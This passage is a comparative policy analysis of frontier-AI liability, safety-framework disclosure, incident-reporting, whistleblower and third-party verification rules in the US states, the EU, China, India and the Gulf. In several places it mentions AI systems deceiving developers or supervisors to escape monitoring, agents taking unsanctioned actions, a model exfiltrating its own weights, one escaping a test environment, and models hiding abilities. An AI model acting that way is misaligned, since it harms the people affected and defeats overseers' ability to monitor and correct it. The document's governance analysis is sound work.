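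### The Gulf

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the volunteers could claim their actual losses, because both countries' civil codes measure compensation by the victim's loss and missed profit. Saudi Arabia's code, which took effect in December 2023, also recognises emotional harm. Neither code has a general provision for punitive damages. For accidental deaths, Saudi courts award a fixed sum known as *diya*, about $80,000 for a Muslim man, so a developer can owe less for a near miss that kills people than for one that injures them.

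Dubai's financial free zone is an exception. Its common-law courts can award up to three times the actual loss when the defendant's conduct was deliberate and particularly egregious. The volunteers would receive at most $60 million, and only if their case fell within the zone's jurisdiction. That normally requires a link to a business there or an agreement to use its courts, and patients in an ordinary hospital elsewhere in the country would have neither. Abu Dhabi's zone applies English common law, which allows punitive damages in a few categories of cases, including those where the defendant calculated that its conduct would earn more than it might owe in compensation. A developer that knowingly deployed a risky model for profit might have to pay such damages, but again only within the zone.

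Raising the multiple would not solve the problem of state ownership. A $1 billion award against Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, would at least move public money to the victims, which a fine would not. But the people who decide how fast Humain moves would lose nothing personally, and they could change the law before the next case. Abu Dhabi's leading developers are similarly close to the state. Weil himself considers liability a weak tool in this situation. The same rulers could easily demand safety from these companies directly, so damages would add little if they wanted caution and would not make up for its absence if they didn't.

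### American judgments abroad

Foreign victims might hope to avoid these weaknesses by suing in the United States, as India did. Many of the leading developers are there, along with their documents and most of their money. But American judges can still decline a case that another country's courts could hear, as they did in the Bhopal case. Weil worries that severe American liability might drive developers abroad. An American court's judgment against them would then be worth little unless they had assets in the United States or a foreign court agreed to enforce it.

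European courts would probably enforce the compensation in an American judgment but be reluctant to enforce the punitive damages. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced about $350,000 of compensation in a California judgment but refused to enforce $400,000 in punitive damages. France's highest court held in 2010 that punitive damages are acceptable in principle, but not if they are out of proportion to the loss. It then refused to enforce an American award in which the punitive damages were roughly equal to the compensation. Italy's Court of Cassation dropped its blanket objection in 2017, provided that the foreign law makes such awards predictable and keeps them proportionate. Punitive damages of fifty times the compensation would have no realistic chance of being enforced in any of the three countries.

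Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but the guidance they follow allows them to refuse the part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. In India, the holder of an American judgment has to file a new lawsuit based on it and wait behind other cases. Courts in the UAE and Saudi Arabia look at whether the other country would enforce their judgments in return (reciprocity), and they refuse to enforce whatever conflicts with public order or Islamic law.

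Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. One such treaty, the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, has been in force for the EU since 2023, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. Even if the Senate approved it, the volunteers could count on European courts to enforce only their $20 million in compensatory damages, because the convention lets a court refuse any damages that do not compensate for actual loss.

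## Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

American legislators have been more willing to require disclosure than to expand damages. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. Developers must follow their plans and report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois also prohibit developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers.

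The developer decides most of what goes into the plan. An early version of New York's act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature dropped the ban in a deal with the governor. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) adds a second reason, that developers hold much of the relevant expertise. California therefore trusts them to design their own safeguards and show their evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Later laws can draw on that evidence.

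Publishing a safety plan lets outsiders compare it with the company's conduct. Incident reports should show where the plan failed, and employees can reveal what the company left out.

### What the three states require

The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier developers", meaning those who train frontier models. Any later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 compute threshold. Only "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must publish a framework. A start-up that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but none of the laws sets a penalty for a start-up that doesn't. The threshold could also miss a dangerous model if a developer finds a way to train it with less compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions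 every year, starting by January 2027.

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what a developer's safety framework must cover. The developer must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) from theft. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm from a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

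With each new model, a large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its voluntary safety policy a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. SB 53 would allow a similar change to the frameworks it requires.

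The main differences are in timing, enforcement and outside checks, as a comparison of SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
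| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
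| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's office comes closest to a conventional regulator, since it can write rules, ask for further reports and charge developers for its running costs.

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and most of the definition requires harm. It covers catastrophic harm, and any death or injury that results from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that one clause can make an event reportable before anyone is hurt. That clause applies when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

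Suppose hospital staff had caught the AI system in Weil's drug-trial example before the first volunteer took the drug. The developer would have nothing to report, because the system had deceived the hospital rather than its developer and nobody was injured. The laws would probably require a report once the 200 volunteers fell ill.

Similar events have happened in testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosures from July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute counted nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems and people. The state laws would require a developer to report such an event only if it caused injury or catastrophic damage, or if the agent had also deceived the developer.

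### Who acts on the information

A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 18 minutes, so the fines alone will not change its behaviour. The laws depend on other people using what the developer publishes.

Ordinary customers are unlikely to act on a developer's published safety framework, because hardly anyone reads one before choosing a chatbot. By contrast, when Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, inspection scores rose because diners could see a bad grade in the window and eat elsewhere. The readers who matter for safety frameworks are specialists, such as journalists, watchdog groups, investors and lawyers.

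In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public. But OpenAI had written the rule and could offer its own reading of it, which is a weakness of any law that enforces a company's own promises.

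Lawsuits by investors and injured people could raise the cost of a broken promise well above $1 million. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over misleading statements that inflated the share price. An injured person could cite a company's breach of its framework as evidence of negligence, although none of the laws gives them a right to sue over the breach itself.

Only the attorneys general can seek the main civil penalties. In Illinois, the money goes into one of the attorney general's own funds, which gives the office a small extra reason to sue. Rivalry between states may matter more. California's attorney general might hesitate to sue one of the state's biggest taxpayers over a false statement, but New York's would not have that concern.

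Federal law could end that rivalry. A draft bill from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's requirements for frontier models closely follow those of the three states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Both this draft and the FRONTIER Act would therefore give developers similar duties under federal law, but fewer independent officials might be able to enforce them.

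Far fewer people can read incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. The public will see only anonymised summaries, due every year from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In California the main reader is the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. It must review the reports and can pass them to other authorities, but SB 53 doesn't let it require developers to change anything. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort incident reports, and they want the state to develop more capacity to evaluate models.

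Employees may know that a published account is wrong long before outsiders do. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection does not cover reports to journalists. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

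In California, an engineer outside the safety team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that are legal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but the state's labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

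Whether employees speak up also depends on the job market. California courts do not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and several rival laboratories are based there. Even so, few people would risk as much money as Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. The press reported on the agreements the next month, and OpenAI dropped the clause and let him keep the shares.

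### Free speech as a limit on disclosure

The First Amendment protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech. Since 1985, American courts have let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, as long as the burden is reasonable. They apply a much stricter test when a state makes a company give its views on a contested subject.

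California has lost two recent cases on this point before the federal appeals court for the western states. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found it probably unconstitutional to require large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California later agreed not to enforce the requirement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

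SB 53 is easier to defend under the First Amendment. Whether a model helped testers plan a biological attack is a question of fact, and developers can choose their own thresholds for concern. A developer's view of whether the remaining risk is catastrophic looks more like an opinion, and experts disagree about such risks. A court could strike down the duty to publish that opinion and keep the duty to publish test results. The ban on false statements is probably the easiest part to defend, because fraud is not protected speech.

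A related case gives some support to this view. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged, partly on free-speech grounds, a different Californian law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. But President Trump's executive order against state AI laws directs officials to identify those that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, so the federal government could also challenge such laws.

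### The European Union

European regulators can ask for more because they do not face this constitutional limit. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter covers large-scale manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the full code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

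A developer that follows the Code sends its framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the main audience for these documents. The developer publishes summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A European journalist may therefore learn more about a model from a document that the developer published for California than from these summaries.

The EU's AI Office can demand further information from developers and evaluate models itself, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. For a developer with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is 900 times the maximum for a violation in California.

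But if the Commission decides not to act, no national authority can enforce the rules on general-purpose models in its place. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The Commission might hold back during a trade dispute with the United States, for example. An American attorney general would have less reason to hold back. The Code also leaves journalists and watchdog groups with less material for pressing the Commission to act.

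The EU and California also disagree about what counts as an incident. Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, examine how governments might decide that an AI incident needs an international response. Schwab and colleagues summarise their comparison of the two laws, which found that even the categories of harm differ. SB 53 is built around catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, and neither has a direct counterpart in the AI Act. The AI Act's "serious incidents" are malfunctions that lead to:

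- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of fundamental rights under EU law
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a malfunctioning chatbot contributed to one user's suicide, its developer might have to report the death in Europe but probably not in California, because the chatbot had neither escaped control nor endangered more than 50 people. If a model deceived its developer but was stopped before it caused harm, the developer might have to report the incident in California but not in Europe.

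The Code narrows this gap by giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report most other serious harm.

Gomez and colleagues found three gaps in the reporting rules. The rules don't count related incidents together when each is too small to report, they include no general duty to report near misses, and they provide no way to escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible. The first gap matters for a model that millions of people use, since a fault could cause widespread harm without any single reportable incident.

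European whistleblower law is broader than SB 53. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. Under the directive, a person can go to the press if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must usually concern a breach of EU law, and an engineer in San Francisco could not rely on a European court to protect their job.

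### China

Chinese developers disclose a lot of information, almost all of it to the state. A company must file a safety assessment with the CAC before it offers a chatbot to the public. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their assessments, which focus on prohibited content such as calls to overthrow the political system. A company's rivals, customers and critics never see its safety plan, so they cannot compare it with the company's conduct.

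China requires incident reports much sooner than the United States does. Since November 2025, most companies have had four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal data would count as significant. These rules concern damage to networks, systems and data. They would probably not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing such damage, although this is the one kind of near miss that the American laws cover.

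China's industry ministry showed in 2021 that it expects to be told first about security flaws. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that servers around the world relied on, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a security partnership with the division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would therefore have good reason to be careful about warning foreign laboratories or the public.

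In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for risks and be more transparent about them. The American state laws would treat a false statement about such a commitment as a violation. In China, the CAC could pressure a company that broke its commitments, but the press could not safely campaign for the CAC to do so.

Employees in China face greater risks than those in California. Chinese law lets companies bar senior and technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law also requires officials to protect "work secrets", information that could cause harm if leaked but is not a state secret. An employee on a government project might not know which information is safe to discuss.

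China's market regulators can pay informants up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for information about serious violations. These rewards help central authorities learn what companies and local officials are hiding, but they aren't available for warning the public.

At the end of 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues online about a new illness that resembled SARS, and police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. China had built a national system for reporting infectious diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003, yet local officials were slow to use it for the first cases of COVID-19. A short legal deadline is of little use if the people who must report expect to be blamed for bad news. Officials could also be slow to report an AI incident that embarrassed a local government or a favoured company.

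*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether a country requires incident reports, whether it covers near misses, and whether there are published official records of specific AI incidents that the authorities have received or handled. Looking for these records is a sensible test because they would show that reports reach someone who acts on them.

### India

Unlike China, India has a press and a public that can use safety disclosures to challenge AI developers. Its newspapers criticise companies and governments, and citizens can bring public-interest cases to the Supreme Court and the High Courts without having suffered harm themselves. But Indian law does not require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, so these critics have less information to use.

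India's closest equivalent to an AI incident-reporting law is a cybersecurity rule that, since 2022, has given companies six hours to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. Reportable incidents include attacks on AI systems and suspicious activity that affects them. An Indian company would have to report the theft of a model's weights from its servers, but not dangerous medical advice given by the model, because no attack would have occurred. Schwab and colleagues likewise found that, across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, reporting duties for AI mostly pass through channels that governments built for other purposes.

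The India AI Governance Guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, to which companies would report voluntarily and without fear of punishment. Voluntary reporting works fairly well in aviation, where pilots can report mistakes confidentially and everyone benefits from safer aircraft. An AI company has less reason to report, since doing so might invite regulation or help its rivals. The database would probably contain more incidents that journalists had already found than incidents only the developer knew about.

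Indian employees could fill this gap, but the law gives those in private companies little protection. Parliament passed a whistleblower law in 2014 that covers only wrongdoing by public officials, and the government has never brought it into force. Company law requires listed firms and some large borrowers to provide an internal channel for complaints, but most AI start-ups are neither.

When Dinesh Thakur discovered that his employer, the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, had falsified test data for its medicines, he had to rely on American law. He took his evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration, and in 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received more than $48 million under a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. An Indian AI engineer would have no comparable route unless their employer did business in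 the United States and had broken a law there.

### The Gulf

The UAE does not appear to require reporting of serious AI incidents. It could quickly impose a requirement by decree, and a regulator close to the ruler might respond faster than California's Office of Emergency Services. The drafters would first have to change the American text, because New York's definition of a "person" covers companies and other non-governmental organisations. Copying it could exempt the state institute that developed the Falcon models.

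Public warnings are harder to replace. Under the UAE's 2021 cybercrime law, anyone who spreads false news or rumours online, or news that contradicts official statements, faces at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). Both minimums double in a crisis. An engineer who said a state-backed model was unsafe after the government had called it safe could break this law, and the penalties would be highest during an emergency, when the warning was most urgent.

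Many AI researchers in the UAE are foreigners whose right to live there depends on their employer. If they lose their job, they usually have a few months at most to find another or leave. Some specialists hold ten-year "golden visas" that do not depend on one employer, which makes a dispute with the company less dangerous but does not protect them from the cybercrime law. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone has its own whistleblower rules, but they protect only reports to the company or the authorities and do not apply in most of the country.

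Saudi Arabia adopted a law in 2024 to protect people who report crimes to the authorities. It could help an employee who uncovers bribery, but a dangerous model may not involve a crime. Reports also go to the state. Companies must report serious leaks of personal data, for example, to the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which has built language models and promotes the country's AI industry. An official there who received an alarming report about a national model would have to decide whether to embarrass colleagues, and outsiders would probably not learn of the decision.

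## Licensed private companies that verify safety

Under the state disclosure laws, a developer can write a weak safety plan and follow it without breaking any rule. Another American proposal would have the developer hire a government-licensed private company to judge whether the plan is good enough.

### From regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

The idea comes mainly from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who calls it "regulatory markets". From 2019 she applied it to AI with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators compete to sell car makers ways to meet it. Each car maker must buy from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw the licence of any whose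 clients miss the target.

Hadfield and Clark thought that governments lacked the staff and speed to write good rules for AI, and that a private regulator could profit by inventing better ones. But a regulator could also win clients by being lenient, so the scheme depends on the government noticing poor results. That is fairly easy with cars, which have accidents every day, but much harder with catastrophes that have never happened.

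In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed a version of the idea in SB 813. The bill would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers that chose to apply. An early version gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, which critics saw as unfairly favouring the industry over victims. The bill stalled in committee.

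The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers and give legal protection to the verifiers rather than the developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first published the scheme in a wider discussion draft, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) dates to 4 June. They introduced the narrower bill on 23 July with two more members from each party. Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of those four, Erin Houchin, as saying that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

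The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's legislation-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. But that month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

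In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) named the bill in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* as one that Republicans might try to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. If it has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to start again, though perhaps in better conditions. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats' victory in November had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election.

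### Who would need a verifier

The bill uses the familiar line of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The Commerce Department could raise that line but not lower it. The duties then grow with the developer's size, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures over the previous 36 months and together with the developer's affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
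|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verifier |

A developer has to meet both dollar tests, so a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. The top tier would probably contain only a few companies, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI.

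In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, much as the Illinois law requires. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), decides whether the framework and the developer's conduct reduce catastrophic risk enough.

The bill would also override state law by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. The sponsors want a single national standard, so the bill would probably invalidate the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, although lawyers could argue that the word "new" exempts existing laws. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

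LawAI, a legal think tank, opposed the June draft as written and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state law, but its preemption has no end date, while the draft's would have ended after three years.

State attorneys general would keep a smaller role. They could request the reports and sue a developer for violations, with fines of up to $1 million a day. But if the federal Attorney General sued the same developer over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could delay a stronger state case by filing a weak one of its own.

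### How verification would work

A company that wants a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must describe the company's tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections, and its staff's qualifications. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate and be satisfied that the company is independent of the AI industry.

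The verifier decides whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. It sets no maximum probability of disaster. Two verifiers could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether the model is acceptable, because one expects AI to bring greater medical benefits. A private company would be deciding how much risk of mass death the public should accept in return for a useful product, which is normally a political decision.

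Developers must give the verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They can impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier must note any serious limit on its access in its report. The review covers models the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells.

Suppose a verifier tests the AI system from Weil's drug-trial example before release and finds that the system deceives its supervisors. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier then has a week to say whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the department an account that includes the verifier's opinion, and publish a summary with a redacted copy of the report.

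The verifier must repeat the assessment at least every six months. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to submit a supplementary report. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check the findings of another.

The developer could still refuse the corrections, although the department's rules could make some of them mandatory. It would face fines under the bill for denying access or failing to reply, but not for rejecting the advice. If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model.

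The bill is also easier to defend in court because it leaves the final decision to an official. American judges have long been wary of laws that give government power to private bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company proposes the charges, because a federal agency supervises the company and makes the final decision. A verifier that only makes recommendations has a similarly limited role.

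### Whether the verifiers would be careful

The sponsors' main argument is speed. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains the June draft and describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technologies as the laboratories they check. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, since the best methods will change. Fathom, a non-profit that also promoted SB 813, adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

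The funding of the existing federal centre for testing AI gives this argument some support. According to Trahan's office, the centre receives about $15 million a year, which is tiny compared with what any large developer spends. But the government would still have to decide whether a verifier's plan is adequate and when its methods have become obsolete, and an agency that knows too little to evaluate a model may also know too little to make those decisions.

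The most familiar problem is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and a verifier with only five possible clients could hardly afford to lose one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed within two years.

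The bill forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result of the yearly audit. It also requires the Commerce Department to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding. The bill itself does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, a practice known as evaluator shopping. A verifier that is too lenient risks losing its licence, but that risk is distant and uncertain compared with the immediate loss of a client.

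There may also be too few qualified firms. The organisations that test frontier models for catastrophic risks, such as METR and Apollo Research, are small, and many people who could staff new ones work for the developers or own shares in them. The bill appears to allow for this shortage. Developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client, so if no firm qualifies, the duty never begins. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether a competitive market is emerging.

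A shortage of verifiers would also weaken the threat of revoking a license. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms in the United States. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted helping rich clients evade taxes, and prosecutors settled for $456 million rather than bring charges that might have left only three. A Commerce Department with two licensed verifiers would have a similar reason not to revoke either license.

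The most debatable part of the bill is the immunity it gives licensed verifiers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury, so a person who lost only a house or a business would have no claim against it. Those who could sue would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just negligence, with clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields vaccine makers in public health emergencies, and adds that a verifier that followed the rules cannot be guilty of it.

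A firm with fifty employees could not insure itself against a trillion-dollar disaster, and it might refuse the work without protection from liability. A cap on damages would also have solved that problem, while keeping the verifier liable for part of the harm. Under the bill, a verifier that carelessly approves a dangerous model risks its licence and its reputation. Those losses matter less to a firm founded recently to serve a single client than to one that expects to stay in business for many years.

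### The European Union

Europe has relied on private certifiers for decades. Before a company can sell a heart valve or a lift in the EU, it usually has to pay for a check by a "notified body", a certification company that a national government has approved. The AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI, mainly AI inside products such as medical devices, but not to general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

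Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts come closest to the American verifiers, with the clear advantage that the developer does not choose them.

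A breast-implant scandal shows what can go wrong when the manufacturer does choose its certifier. From about 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which made them more likely to rupture. More than 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. PIP's notified body, the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system year after year. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and its founder later went to prison.

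Thousands of women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, because the manufacturer, PIP, was no longer there to pay them. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked the German courts for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never looked at its business records. Schmitt argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices.

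In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine records. But if it has evidence that a device may be defective, it must take all the necessary steps to find out. The court left compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany. French courts disagreed with one another for years. In 2018 France's highest court revived the women's claims, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

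Under the FRONTIER Act's rules, the French women would have lost at once, because negligence would not be enough. Their case also shows why a claim against the verifier matters. Weil assumes that a developer can pay at least some of the damages, but a developer that causes a disaster may go bankrupt, as PIP did. However, it took more than a decade to hold TÜV Rheinland liable in France, and French government inspectors, not lawsuits, uncovered the fraud when they visited the factory.

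The American bill is stronger than the old European rules in one respect. It entitles verifiers to see records and speak to staff, so a verifier could not argue, as TÜV Rheinland did, that such checks were not part of its job. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to carry liability insurance and to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. But few certifiers qualified under the new rules in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 so that hospitals would not run out of devices. Good certifiers will be even harder to find for frontier models than for implants, which companies have sold since the 1960s.

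The EU's Digital Services Act is a more recent precedent. It makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit of how they handle risks to society. The law limits what other work an auditor may do for the platform and forbids fees that depend on the result. Large accounting firms have done many of these audits. European officials could adapt this arrangement for AI developers, though an accounting firm that can review a moderation policy may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

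### China

China has many organisations that test AI, but most belong to the state or depend on it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, tests and grades models. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes detailed studies of frontier risks and also builds its own models. Concordia AI, a small consultancy in Beijing, is more independent and publishes risk tests too, but has no official power over developers.

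State testers avoid one of the American problems, because a developer cannot easily take its business away from a ministry. But a state tester can belong to the same authority that judges its reports, a problem Chinese officials know well. In 2015 the Communist Party's anti-corruption inspectors criticised the environment ministry over the companies that assessed the environmental impact of construction projects. Some belonged to institutes under the ministry or to local environmental bureaus, the same authorities that approved the projects. Builders had good reason to hire them, since the regulator was unlikely to object to a report from its own subsidiary. The Chinese press called them "red-top intermediaries", after the hats of imperial officials, and the ministry ordered them to cut their official ties by the end of 2016.

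An AI tester under the industry ministry could be just as compromised, because that ministry is also responsible for making Chinese AI succeed. The tester would probably be strict about whatever the leadership cares about most. Chinese developers test carefully for banned political content because they expect the authorities to check. If the leadership cared as much about loss of control, state testers could enforce safeguards against it too, possibly faster than American verifiers. But no one outside the state could correct them if they were wrong.

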